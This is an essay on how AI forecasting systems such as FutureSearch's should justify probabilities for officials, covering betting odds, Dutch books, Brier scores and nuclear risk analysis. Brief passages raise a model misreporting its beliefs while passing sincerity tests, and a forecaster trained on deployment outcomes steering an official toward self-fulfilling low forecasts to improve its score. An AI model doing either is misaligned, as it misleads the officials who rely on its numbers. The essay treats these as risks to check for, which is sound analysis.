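# What justification an AI advisor owes for the probabilities it gives decision-makers

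## Two meanings of a stated probability and three ways to present it

An AI forecaster is a program that estimates how likely a future event is. Most combine a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, with software that guides it through web research before it produces a number. When an official uses that number, the program becomes an AI advisor, while someone else makes the decision and is responsible for it. Human experts in engineering, weather forecasting and intelligence work have long been in the same position, and people disagree about what such an expert owes besides the number. Some think a good record is enough. Others want to see how the expert reached the number, or at least to hear how much the expert doesn't know. Part of the disagreement is philosophical, because it depends on what a probability is.

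In a small trial in July 2026, Alexander asked an AI system built by the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the US rate of respiratory infections such as colds would fall by half by 2040 (*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, 2026). The launch of a $500 million philanthropic fund prompted the question. The fund plans to rely on drugs that protect against many respiratory viruses at once and on equipment that cleans indoor air (Intercept, *Ending respiratory infections*). Two minutes in, the system had started three sub-agents, each with its own research task, and had read 16 websites. After five minutes it answered 7%, with 212 sources, at a cost of $8.

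It also gave four reasons. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and fifty years of work on vaccines against them has failed. Intercept's products are at least five to seven years from sale, which leaves little time for trials, approval and mass use. People may not bother to use a nasal spray regularly against a mild illness, and refitting buildings with air cleaners is expensive. The US doesn't routinely count colds, so a halving would be hard to demonstrate even if it happened.

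Alexander then tried a rival system, Preseen, which put the chance at 8.8%. A human superforecaster (someone with one of the most accurate records in forecasting tournaments) said 5 to 10%, depending on how she interpreted an ambiguity in the wording.

### What an official could do with the 7%

For some decisions, a health department official who receives the forecast needs only the number. Suppose she can spend $1 million now on a plan that pays off only if there are half as many infections. The spending is worthwhile if the payoff exceeds about $14 million (1 divided by 0.07). With Preseen's 8.8%, the threshold is about $11 million. The two forecasts lead to different decisions only if the payoff lies between these thresholds.

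Now suppose she is deciding whether to spend public money on air cleaning for schools, hoping to make the halving more likely. The 7% is nearly useless for this because she needs to know how much the spending would change the probability. The difficulty of counting colds is also a problem. If infections halve but nobody can verify it, the question probably counts as a "no", so the remaining 93% includes some futures in which infections did halve. If she cares about colds and not about proof, she would want to separate those futures from the rest, but she can't tell from the number and the four reasons whether they account for one percentage point or five.

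### Betting odds and model output

On the betting-odds view, a probability is a degree of belief, measured by the odds at which its holder would accept a bet. Someone who believes there is a 7% chance that infections will halve should be willing to pay up to 7 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if they do, and to sell the same ticket for anything above 7 cents. The price includes no specific claim about viruses or air filters, so the justification for relying on it comes mostly from facts about the bettor: a good record on past questions, probabilities that are consistent with one another, and a willingness to act on the stated number.

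That last condition is odd to apply to a program, which has no money and may not want anything. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested it without assuming anything about a model's preferences. They gave language models medical cases and asked for the probability that the patient had a given condition. In a separate session, they gave the model the same case and asked it to decide whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer. If the stated probability sums up everything relevant that the model acts on, someone who already knows the probability should learn nothing more about the patient from the decision.

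In all sixteen pairings of model and task, the model's decision carried information beyond its stated probability. Adding the decision cut the error in predicting who was ill by 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout, and by 5 to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1. So for the stronger models, the stated number is a fair but incomplete guide to how they act. These tasks were diagnoses with three options, which are quite different from a forecast about 2040. Even a pass would not have proved that a model was sincere because, as Yamin and colleagues point out, a sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport its beliefs and still pass.

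The other reading takes the 7% as the result of a calculation. A model-backed probability comes from an explicit model whose structure, data and assumptions other people can inspect. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, describes how engineers build one, with a method that grew up around nuclear power plants in the 1970s. The analyst lists the scenarios that lead to the event and breaks each into steps. Each step then gets a probability that takes the earlier steps as given, and the analyst multiplies along the chain, by the rule

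p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B given A).

The "given A" matters because steps are often linked. An earthquake can knock out a pump and its backup together, and an analyst who treats the two failures as independent will greatly underestimate the probability of the disaster. Paté-Cornell also wants analysts to disclose and discuss their data sources.

FutureSearch's four reasons describe a chain of this kind, but without a probability for each step. With invented numbers, the chain might start with a 40% chance that a good enough product exists in time. If it does, there might be a 50% chance that it is approved and mass-produced, then a 50% chance that enough people and buildings use it, and then a 70% chance that anyone can show the result.

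0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.07

The official can now drop the last factor, because she doesn't care about proof, and get 10%. If she thinks a public programme would raise the chance of sufficient use from 50% to 80%, the original 7% becomes about 11%. Under this reading, the estimate is justified because she, or anyone who distrusts her, can check each link and put in a better figure, and the record of whoever built the model matters less.

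The two readings overlap. There are no statistics on how often a drug against 200 viruses succeeds, so the 40% would have to come from somebody's judgment. Paté-Cornell openly accepts this. Where data are missing, her method uses Bayesian probability, a degree of belief informed by all the available evidence, including expert opinion. Such a model breaks one large judgment into several smaller ones that people can debate separately.

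### Three formats, and why prose is not one of them

An advisor can present the forecast as a bare number, which is a single probability without reasons, model or range. It can present an exposed model, which is the calculation in a form that lets the reader change an input and rerun it. Or it can give a range, such as 3% to 15%, either in place of the single probability or around it.

A range around a probability describes how firmly the evidence fixes that probability, but other things are easily mistaken for one. The human superforecaster's 5 to 10% covered two ways of reading the question. Alexander's example of what a forecaster has to ask is whether the total number of colds should halve, or the number of people who catch one in a given year. A percentile interval describes possible outcomes. For example, when asked how far a $9 charge would cut weekday traffic into central Chicago,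 FutureSearch's system gave a middle estimate of 12.5%, with one chance in ten of a cut below 5.9% and one in ten of a cut above 20%.

What Alexander received was a number with a rationale, that is, with reasons in prose, and this is still the standard product. According to the documentation in FutureSearch's *Forecast*, a yes/no question returns a whole-number percentage and a rationale with citations. The system also holds the percentage between 3 and 97, which matters to anyone who worries about rare disasters, because a 3% may then stand for one chance in thirty or one in a million. (The limits must be newer than Alexander's trial or absent from the consumer app, since he got a 1% on another question.)

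A rationale is much better than nothing, but it is not an exposed model. A reader who rejects the fourth reason can't work out a new probability from the prose. FutureSearch's chief executive, Dan Schwarz, made this point himself two years earlier. *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* (Schwarz, 2024) divided a rationale into facts, reasons and models, and valued models because they contain "numbers you can adjust that directly change the conclusion".

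The prose also may not be faithful, meaning that it may not report what produced the answer, even if no deceit is involved. According to *AI forecasting in 2026: what 11 analyses say*, 86% of the winning programs in a fall 2025 tournament combined several forecasts into one, and an account of one forecast can't fully explain an average of many. FutureSearch's system now adjusts each answer after the research is over to fit the company's other forecasts, though the app tells the user when this has happened.

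Neither a rationale nor an exposed model reveals the neural network, the billions of numerical weights the language model uses to turn input text into output text. In the edited interview transcript *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from The Transcript Desk, Schwarz says that some of the judgment in an AI forecast will never be fully legible, and compares it to a chess grandmaster who sees the right move and can't explain it. He adds that human superforecasters have the same trouble. Separately, the company keeps secret most of its method for getting from research to a number. An exposed model partly gets around the illegibility of the network. If an AI proposes 40% for the first link in the chain, a virologist can dispute that figure without knowing how the network arrived at it.

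### Terms for judging a forecaster

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 7% probability, about seven of them happen. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

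The Brier score also rewards telling the wet days from the dry ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For example, a forecaster might give 7% to something that didn't happen, 70% to something that did, and 60% to something that didn't.

[(0.07 − 0)² + (0.70 − 1)² + (0.60 − 0)²] / 3 = (0.0049 + 0.09 + 0.36) / 3 ≈ 0.15

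Lower scores are better, zero is perfect, and answering 50% to every question earns 0.25. A score on a single question is weak evidence of forecasting skill. If infections haven't halved by 2040, FutureSearch's 7% will score 0.0049 and Preseen's 8.8% will score 0.0077. If they have, both will score badly, but that won't prove either forecast wrong, since 7% events do happen. Developers therefore test their systems on large batches of questions. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* reports scores on 1,907 questions with known answers, which the programs must forecast from a frozen copy of the internet.

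Probabilities are coherent when they obey the rules of probability. If the chance of a halving is 7%, the chance of no halving has to be 93%. AI forecasters that take one question at a time can easily break these rules. FutureSearch's *The shared world model behind every forecast* describes mutually exclusive outcomes whose probabilities add up to more than 100%, and a question that returns a different number an hour later, which the company "used to see a lot". Its adjustment step is meant to fix these inconsistencies, and it improved the Brier scores of all nine systems the company tried it on, though by 0.0031 at most. Coherence is also different from acting on one's stated beliefs. Yamin and colleagues tested for both, and models that did well on one did not necessarily do well on the other.

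A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. Schwarz describes the habit of using one as asking what happened the last ten times something like this occurred. The hard part is deciding which past cases are similar enough to count. FutureSearch's system used fifty years of failed cold vaccines, which makes a halving look unlikely. Intercept compares its project with the campaign against waterborne disease, in which clean water and new medicines made cholera and typhoid rare across much of the world within decades. Both are real precedents, and a reader who sees only the 7% can't tell how much weight each received.

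### Chance and ignorance

A probability can also mix two kinds of uncertainty, which Paté-Cornell explains with a die. If the die is fair, each face has a probability of one in six, and only the result of the throw is uncertain. Risk analysts call this aleatory uncertainty, or chance. If the die may be loaded and nobody knows how, the probabilities themselves are uncertain. Analysts call this epistemic uncertainty, or ignorance. Combining both in one number is convenient for calculation, but the reader can't separate them. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a policy brief on catastrophic risk, Lohn (2026) shows that an expert with ample evidence on both sides and one with almost no evidence either way can both give a probability of 25%.

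Most of the uncertainty in the colds forecast seems to come from ignorance, because nobody knows yet whether a safe drug can work against so many viruses. Some of this will become clearer, since Intercept hopes for mid-stage trial results on its first candidates within three to four years. An official who can wait until 2030 to decide would want to know this, because waiting reduces uncertainty that comes from ignorance but not uncertainty that comes from chance, such as the roll of a fair die.

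### The question

The question is what an AI advisor must supply along with a probability, to which reader, and for which kind of decision. An official who makes many small, reversible choices may need only the number and evidence of a good record. Her analyst, who has the department's own figures on vaccine uptake, needs a way to factor them into the estimate. A legislative committee that asks three years later why the department spent the money on air filters will want to know what it relied on at the time, and may not be satisfied to hear that the system is usually right.

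A good track record does not by itself make a probability usable or persuasive. Schwarz reports that executives often glance at a chart of his forecasters' calibration, nod, and ask how they are supposed to use it. Alexander, who thinks the best programs now roughly equal the best human forecasters, asked the same two systems about a US-China treaty to slow down AI, a cause his own movement funds heavily. FutureSearch gave 1% and Preseen 2.2%. He set both numbers aside, arguing that the systems have not proved themselves on this sort of event, and admitted that this was "a bad look". With only the two percentages to go on, he could either defer to them or dismiss them, whereas a calculation might have let him find the assumption he disagreed with.

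## The argument for a single number: probability as betting odds

### Measuring a belief by its price

Anyone who says that a probability is a degree of belief has to explain how to measure that belief. In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", the English philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring it by the odds at which a person would bet. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently arrived at a similar theory a few years later, and in 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage developed these ideas into a general account of rational choice.

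As Singpurwalla (2008) explains in *On the Quantification of Uncertainty and Enhancing Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, de Finetti and Savage treated probability as a personal disposition to take either side of a bet. Two people can then have different probabilities for the same event, and one person's can change from day to day. Andrei Kolmogorov, who gave probability its axioms, instead thought of it as an objective chance, the frequency that an event would approach if the same conditions recurred without end. De Finetti rejected that view, declaring that "Probability does not exist" when he introduced his main work on the subject.

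Betting odds are attractive in practice because an advisor can give them even when no frequency is available. Nobody can rerun the years to 2040 a thousand times and count how often respiratory infections halve. When Singpurwalla advised the US government on bioterrorism, he preferred personal probabilities for much the same reason, since attacks don't repeat under fixed conditions as valve failures do.

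The definition includes "either side" because a person who knows she will be the buyer has a reason to name a low price, and one who knows she will be the seller has a reason to name a high one. If she must name the price before she learns which she will be, she has no reason to set it too low or too high.

Money is still an imperfect measure. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, imagines someone who thinks it four times as likely as not that the ice on a lake will bear a skater. She should be glad to bet $1 on it at even odds, but she might sensibly refuse to bet $1,000, even though her opinion of the ice hasn't changed. Jeffrey compares betting odds to a column of mercury, which reliably indicates temperature only within a certain range. The usual solution is to measure the stakes in utility, meaning how much the person values each result. Ramsey went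 further in a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, where he stopped treating probability as a psychological quantity and treated it as a consistency condition on the theory that people maximise expected utility (the value of each possible result, weighted by its probability).

### Bets that lose whatever happens

Suppose an AI advisor gives a 60% probability that infections will halve by 2040 and, in answer to a separate question, a 60% probability that they won't. On the betting-odds view, it should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if infections halve and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if they don't. A bookmaker who sells it both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out $1, so the advisor loses 20 cents whether or not infections halve. If the advisor instead gave each outcome 40%, the bookmaker could buy both tickets from it for 80 cents and collect $1.

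Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The advisor avoids this one only if its two prices add up to exactly $1. Even a small excess causes a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of a person who assigns 51% to each side and so pays $1.02 for a certain $1.

The same method enforces the multiplication rule that engineers use for chains of events. Say the advisor gives a 40% chance that a good enough drug exists in time, and a 50% chance that regulators approve it if it exists. Multiplied, these give 20%, but the advisor says 30% for the two together. The bookmaker sells it a ticket on both events for 30 cents and then assembles the same ticket more cheaply out of the advisor's other prices:

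1. He buys half a ticket on the drug's existence for 20 cents. It pays 50 cents if the drug exists.
2. He agrees now to pay 50 cents for a ticket on approval, with the purchase cancelled if there is no drug.

If there is a drug, the payout from his half ticket buys the approval ticket, which pays him $1 if the drug is approved. He has spent 20 cents on a payoff he sold for 30 cents, so he keeps 10 cents whether or not there is ever a drug.

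An AI advisor has no money to lose to a bookmaker, but an official who follows its advice does. Suppose two projects cost $1 million each. One returns $1.8 million if infections halve, and the other returns $1.8 million if they don't. If the advisor gives each outcome a 60% probability, each project has an expected return of $1.08 million, so both look worth funding. But exactly one of them will pay out, so an official who funds both is certain to lose $200,000. Ramsey's later reading therefore applies to advice too, because incoherent probabilities can't all guide one sensible set of decisions.

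Coherence allows very different probabilities for the same event. An advisor that gives 7% to a halving and 93% to none pays $1 for the pair of tickets and gets $1 back, and so does an advisor that says 70% and 30%. If 7% is the better estimate, a trader who knows this can sell the second advisor tickets on a halving at 70 cents each and will probably profit, but the profit isn't guaranteed. The Dutch book argument concerns only guaranteed losses, so it gives no reason to prefer either advisor.

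The argument also depends on disputed premises. One is that the advisor has a single price at which it will both buy and sell a bet, which defenders of ranges deny. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ramsey mentioned the argument only in passing, and there has been considerable debate about what he meant to show and whether a cogent version exists. Statisticians also seem to rely on such foundations less than they did. *Bayesian Statistics in Scientific Induction* reports that Bayesians once justified their approach by its axioms and now more often point to computing power and the fit with machine learning.

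Coherence is an easy test for faults, though, and it can be applied before outcomes are known. It requires answers to several questions, since a single probability has nothing to conflict with. It must also account for when each answer was given. If a system gives 7% now and 9% an hour later, a trader can buy a ticket from it for 7 cents and sell it back for 9. That is a fault if the system had the same evidence both times, but if news arrived in between, the change may be a response to it.

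### Why the honest number scores best

Betting needs an opponent. A scoring rule gives a forecaster a similar reason for honesty without one. Let p be the advisor's actual degree of belief in an event and q the number it reports. If the event happens, its Brier score is (1 − q)², and if not, q². By its own lights the first has probability p and the second 1 − p, so the score it expects is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

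The term p(1 − p) doesn't depend on the report, and (q − p)² is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The advisor therefore does best by reporting what it believes. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper.

Under the squared penalty, an advisor that believes 7% expects a penalty of 0.065 if it reports 7% and 0.082 if it reports 20%. Many natural-looking rules don't favor honest reports in this way. If the penalty were the plain distance between report and outcome, without squaring, the same advisor would expect a penalty of 0.13 for reporting 7% and only 0.07 for reporting 0%. It would therefore do best by reporting 0% for every unlikely event.

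The Brier score gives forecasters little incentive to be honest near the ends of the scale. A forecaster who believes 7% but says 0% adds only 0.0049 to their expected score. FutureSearch's 3% floor adds only about 0.0009 to its system's expected score on an event whose real chance is one in a million, which barely changes an average Brier score. The logarithmic score, which is also proper, penalizes false certainty more heavily, and its penalty for saying 0% about something that happens is infinite.

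The algebra shows which report is best for a given belief. An advisor that sincerely believes 70% gets its best expected score by saying 70%, even if that belief is foolish, and only outcomes over many questions will expose the error. The algebra also assumes that the forecaster wants a good score on average. In a contest where only first place counts, exaggeration can improve the chance of winning, because an extreme set of answers will occasionally beat everyone else's and bad scores the rest of the time don't matter.

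### Betting without money

Training on a proper scoring rule gives a workable substitute for willingness to bet in a program that has nothing to lose. Take all the training questions to which a model gives the same answer q, and let f be the share of those events that happened. By the same algebra as before, the average Brier score over these questions is (q − f)² + f(1 − f), so training that lowers the score pushes q towards f. This works even if the model doesn't want or believe anything. Someone with real money could buy or sell tickets on such questions at the resulting q and break even on average, at least against opponents with no more information than the model.

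Calculating a Brier score after the fact doesn't change a model's probabilities unless the developer uses the results to choose or adjust systems. Even successful training on scores applies only to the stated probabilities. Yamin and colleagues found that models' decisions reflected information that their stated probabilities left out, and better scores wouldn't necessarily close that gap.

Training also needs questions with known answers. Nobody can score a forecast about 2040 yet, so a developer has to hope that habits learned on short-term questions carry over to long-term ones. Human bettors have the same difficulty, and a bet that won't settle until 2040 gives them little incentive to be accurate today.

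The derivation treats p as fixed, but an advisor's number may influence the event. Suppose that if the advisor says 20%, the official decides the goal is worth pursuing and funds air cleaning, and the chance of a halving is then 20%. If it says 5%, she gives up, and the chance is then 5%. Both reports are accurate, but the leftover term p(1 − p) is 0.16 in the first case and about 0.05 in the second, so an advisor that seeks the lowest score has a reason to discourage her. A forecaster trained on the results of its own advice might face this incentive, unlike one trained only on questions it can't affect, so developers who use outcomes from deployment as training data should check for it.

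### Probabilities from the advisor, values from the official

The betting-odds view also appeals to governments because it is supposed to keep the advisor's values out of the official's decision. This idea comes from an exchange in the 1950s. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't avoid ethical judgments in their work. No evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In his examples, we should want much more confidence before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

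Jeffrey agreed that acceptance requires values, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. In his example, a physician must decide whether to inject a child with polio vaccine from a batch that may contain live virus, and a veterinarian must decide whether to give it to a pet monkey. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of live virus is 1%, that protection by a good batch is worth 1 unit to either patient, and that live virus would do 1,000 units of harm to the child and 20 to the monkey. The expected benefit is 0.99 units for each patient. The expected harm is 10 units for the child and 0.2 for the monkey, so the physician should refuse the batch and the veterinarian should use it. A scientist who calls the batch "safe" or "unsafe" gives one of them the wrong advice, and applying the strictest standard would wrongly deny the monkey the vaccine. If the scientist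 reports the 1% chance instead, the physician and the veterinarian can each weigh it against the harm to their own patient.

Rudner anticipated this reply. He wrote that stating that the probability is 1% means accepting the hypothesis that it is 1%, and that accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than any other hypotheses. His answer makes sense on the betting-odds view, because someone can name a price for a bet without first deciding that a separate claim about the correct price is well enough supported. Still, Jeffrey called Rudner's objection one of the weightiest against his position and allowed that the difficulties might be fatal. He also admitted that his picture looked nothing like ordinary science, in which textbooks state Maxwell's equations without attaching a percentage. AI forecasters,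 whose main product is the percentage, are closer to Jeffrey's ideal scientist than most scientists have been.

Values can still influence how someone produces the number. *Making Uncertainties Explicit* concludes that Jeffrey's ideal is achievable where choices of method add little further uncertainty and where people are unlikely to manipulate or misunderstand the result. The 3% floor is a choice of method that is harmless in a sales forecast but could be serious for a reactor. Rudner's remedy was for scientists to become precise about their value judgments. For an AI advisor, that would include disclosing limits like this floor next to the number.

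The form of the report matters too. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* revived Rudner's conclusion for advisors. In a passage that Blessenohl and Sarikaya (2022) quote in *Science advice*, she considers a scientist who must choose between reporting medium and high confidence. The scientist would have to guess which policy each phrase would lead to, and how good or bad the results would be. A system that answers in whole percentages has far less of this discretion, except near the ends of the scale.

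A more recent objection concerns the work advisors do before anyone gives a probability. In an abstract for a University of Sydney philosophy seminar, circulated by Cox (2025), Cristian Larroulet Philippi and Ahmad Elabbar argue that reporting degrees of belief doesn't achieve the division of labour Jeffrey hoped for. In Jeffrey's examples, the hypothesis and the options are already given. Real advisors help decide which policies to consider, which states of the world to distinguish and which outcomes to count. Officials even need them to put figures on how good or bad the outcomes are. Larroulet Philippi and Elabbar hold that nobody can do this work without making value judgments, and their main example is the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

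The colds forecast supports them. Whether to count infections or infected people depends partly on what matters, and so does the choice of a halving as the target, since a fall of 30% might prevent a great deal of illness. The official can make these choices herself if she writes the question. If she instead asks an AI advisor what she should be worried about, and it picks the events, thresholds and dates, it has made many of the value judgments before it reports any probability. This doesn't make "safe" or "unsafe" a better answer than "1%", but it means an advisor can steer the decision even when it reports its probabilities honestly.

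### Advice that aims at the official's beliefs

Blessenohl and Sarikaya compare three rules for scientists who advise policymakers. Scientists could say only what they have high confidence in, which usually means stating the uncertainty, or they could say whatever they expect to lead to the best policy. Blessenohl and Sarikaya propose instead that scientists say whatever they expect to make the policymaker's degrees of belief most accurate.

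They suggest measuring accuracy by squared distance from the truth, as in the Brier score, so the earlier derivation applies. An advisor who believes 70% expects 70% to be the most accurate belief anyone could hold on the question, and will therefore try to bring the official's belief close to 70%.

Blessenohl and Sarikaya object on democratic grounds to advising for the best policy. An official can listen to a campaigner's moral arguments and reject them. But if a scientist's moral views shape what she says about the facts, the official can escape those views only by ignoring the science, which would be reckless. We also can't expect the slants of many scientists to cancel out. Blessenohl and Sarikaya cite a US survey in which 81% of scientists were Democrats or leaned that way, against 52% of the public. Slants seem even less likely to cancel out if many officials consult the same few AI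 systems.

Blessenohl and Sarikaya argue against always stating the uncertainty, because decision-makers may not take it in. In one study they cite, policymakers tended to ignore information about the variance of estimates. In another, people seemed to find a risk of one in a million less credible than a risk of one in a thousand. If a precise statement would confuse the official, Blessenohl and Sarikaya would let the scientist simplify, as an astrophysicist does in a public lecture on black holes, where the audience knows the account is simplified.

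The rule's proponents acknowledge that it seems to require lies when lies would work. Suppose an official habitually halves every probability she hears. Under the rule, an advisor who wants her to believe 7% should say 14%. For an AI advisor, this would be a bad policy even if nobody objected to the dishonesty. The 14% would go into the files, where a colleague who doesn't halve probabilities would take it at face value. Scoring the advisor's stated probabilities would also no longer measure how good its underlying estimates are, because the numbers would be tailored to each listener. An AI advisor can keep the useful part of the proposal by adapting its explanation to the reader while giving everyone the same number.

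The proposal is also limited when the official knows things the advisor doesn't, because accuracy here means the accuracy the advisor expects. If her department has unpublished figures on how few people use nasal sprays, fully adopting the advisor's 7% would discard those figures. She should combine them with the advisor's estimate, and to do that she needs some idea of what the 7% already takes into account.

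### What the view counts as enough

On the betting-odds view, an AI advisor that gives a single number owes evidence of coherence and a good record. The official's staff can test coherence before relying on a forecast by asking for the chance of the event and of its opposite, and for the chance of each step and of the whole chain. Singpurwalla recommends testing an expert's coherence with more than one query. He also advises consulting several experts and allowing for correlation between them. The similarity of FutureSearch's 7% and Preseen's 8.8% may therefore be weak confirmation, because two systems that read the same websites may make the same mistake.

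Two advisors can both be coherent when one says 7% and the other says 70%, and only outcomes can show which is more accurate. An advisor therefore also needs a record of many scored forecasts, made before the answers were known, on questions similar to the one at hand. Singpurwalla, who defends personal probabilities, accepts that many people object to their routine use, especially in public policy, and recommends calibrating them against hard data wherever such data exist.

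On this view, a forecaster doesn't have to explain her estimates. If her probabilities are consistent with one another and have scored well over many questions, she has given the official all the justification she owes.

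## The argument for showing the model: engineering practice and public reasons

When an event has never happened, a forecaster can't build up a record of predicting it, so engineers justify its probability by showing how they calculated it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had no such record for reactor meltdowns. When it published the *Reactor Safety Study* in 1975, American power reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown. That was some evidence against a chance as high as 1 in 100 per reactor per year, which would have made such a run only 13% likely. But it couldn't distinguish a chance of 1 in 2,000 from 1 in 20,000, because 200 reactor-years without a meltdown were at least 90% likely under either.

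### How engineers calculate the chance of a disaster

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, boil a risk analysis down to three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it happens, what are the consequences? The answers form a list in which each scenario s has a probability p and a consequence x, and the risk is the whole list:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

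According to the National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014), the nuclear industry and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in particular have used this definition. Kaplan and Garrick reject the common shortcut of defining risk as probability times consequence. By that formula, a 1-in-1,000 chance of a thousand deaths equals one certain death, though few people would plan for the two the same way.

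To find the scenarios, engineers draw two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from an initial failure, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works or fails. A fault tree starts from an unwanted result, such as the loss of emergency cooling, and works backward to the broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. Causes in a fault tree are joined with an "and" if all of them must occur to produce the result, and with an "or" if any one is enough.

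Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cooling pipe bursts once in 1,000 years of operation. Emergency cooling then needs at least one of two pumps, each of which fails to start 1 time in 100. If these failures are independent, both pumps fail 1 time in 10,000. But both run on the same power supply, which is down 1 time in 1,000. Cooling fails if both pumps fail to start or the power is out, and the chance of that is about 1.1 in 1,000. Multiplying by the chance of a burst pipe gives about 1.1 in a million per year. An analyst who overlooked the shared supply would have estimated 1 in 10 million per year.

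The plant's owner can also use the calculation to decide what to buy. A third pump would lower the risk by less than a tenth, while a second, independent power supply would lower it by a factor of about eleven. The owner could not learn this from the final figure alone, even if it were exactly right.

According to Paté-Cornell, failure rates can come from the system's own operating records, records of similar equipment elsewhere, tests, engineering models and expert opinion. For the first nuclear power plants, the best operating experience came from the reactors in US Navy submarines. The analysts then work out the consequences of failures. The *Reactor Safety Study* did this for 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and number of people exposed.

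### The 7% with its working shown

The same method gives the official something to argue with in the colds forecast. To keep the arithmetic short, take the invented chain from earlier and merge its last two steps, sufficient use and proof of the result, into one:

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.07

The 0.35 is just the earlier 0.5 for sufficient use times the 0.7 for proof.

A virologist who thinks 40% is far too optimistic for the chance of a good enough product can change it to 10%, which lowers the forecast to about 2%. She and the official then know which factor they disagree about. The first drug trials might settle the disagreement, because they mainly provide evidence about that factor.

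She might instead complain that the steps are linked in a way the analyst missed. Suppose the analyst took the 50% from the approval rate of drugs in general. A drug that has passed the first step already works safely against many viruses, so regulators should be more likely to approve it than an average candidate, and people should be more likely to take it. If the second factor rises to 70% and the third to 50%, the forecast doubles to 14%, even though the estimate of scientific success hasn't changed.

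Nate Silver, an American election forecaster, seems to have made this mistake in 2015. The blogger titotal retells the case in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, reasoning that Trump had to survive six stages with a 50% chance at each. But a candidate who survives the early stages has shown strengths that will probably help in the later ones. If passing the first stage had raised Trump's chance at each of the other five to 80%, his overall chance would have been 16%. Silver later acknowledged that his estimate was far too low. Because he had published the multiplication, other people could see where it had probably gone wrong.

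The colds chain also includes only one way infections could halve, through new products. They might also halve because far more people work from home, or for a reason nobody has thought of. If these other routes add 2 percentage points, the forecast should be 9%. Kaplan and Garrick deal with forgotten scenarios by adding one called "other" and estimating its probability from the available evidence, including the fact that nothing in that category has happened yet. This gives a critic a figure to dispute, but the figure can't be precise, for the same reason that 200 clean reactor-years couldn't produce a precise one.

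Multiplying the factors also compounds their errors. If each of the three could be half or double its stated value, the product could be anything from just under 1% to 56%. An official who sees the factors can calculate this range herself, but she shouldn't take the equation as a sign that the 7% is precise.

### The reactor study under review

The *Reactor Safety Study* took three years, 60 people and about $4 million. Its team put the chance of a meltdown at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and said the true figure might be five times higher or lower. For the 100 reactors the team expected by 1980, this meant a 1-in-200 chance each year. In their summary, the team noted that an accident at any of those 100 reactors and a meteor striking an American population center had the same chance of killing 1,000 people in a given year.

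The study was controversial, and in 1977 the NRC set up a seven-member review panel that included past critics and defenders. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) endorsed the method but found serious faults in how the study team had applied it. They couldn't tell whether the meltdown figure was too high or too low, but they were sure the team had greatly understated the uncertainty.

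One of their examples concerns control rods, which stop the chain reaction. The team wanted the chance that three neighboring rods would all fail, given that a single rod failed about 1 time in 10,000. If the failures were independent, the chance was 1 in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred came from a cause that disabled all the rods, it was 1 in a million. The team treated these as lower and upper bounds and took the square root of their product, which gave 1 in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The lower bound was far too low, and nothing justified placing the answer midway between the two on a logarithmic scale. An ordinary average would have been about 500 times higher.

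This method caused more uproar than any other probability calculation in the study, although many others were at least as important to the conclusions. Lewis and colleagues attributed this to its well-defined mathematics. On more subjective points, each side told the other it was wrong, but neither could prove it. This is good evidence that showing a calculation makes errors easier to prove. It also suggests that critics will concentrate on the parts they can check, which may not be the most important ones.

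A second example comes from the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which knocked out several safety systems that were supposed to fail independently. The last four of the reactor's relief valves stopped working after five and a half hours. The team wanted to know how likely they had been to fail sooner, when the danger would have been greater, and calculated 63%. The formula they used assumes that a valve is as likely to fail in one minute as in the next, but these valves worked by compressed air, which ran out after frequent use. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that, by the same formula, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank has a 15% chance of going 500 on the next. To find this mistake, someone had to see the formula and know how the valves worked. The 63% alone would not have revealed it, and neither would checking the arithmetic.

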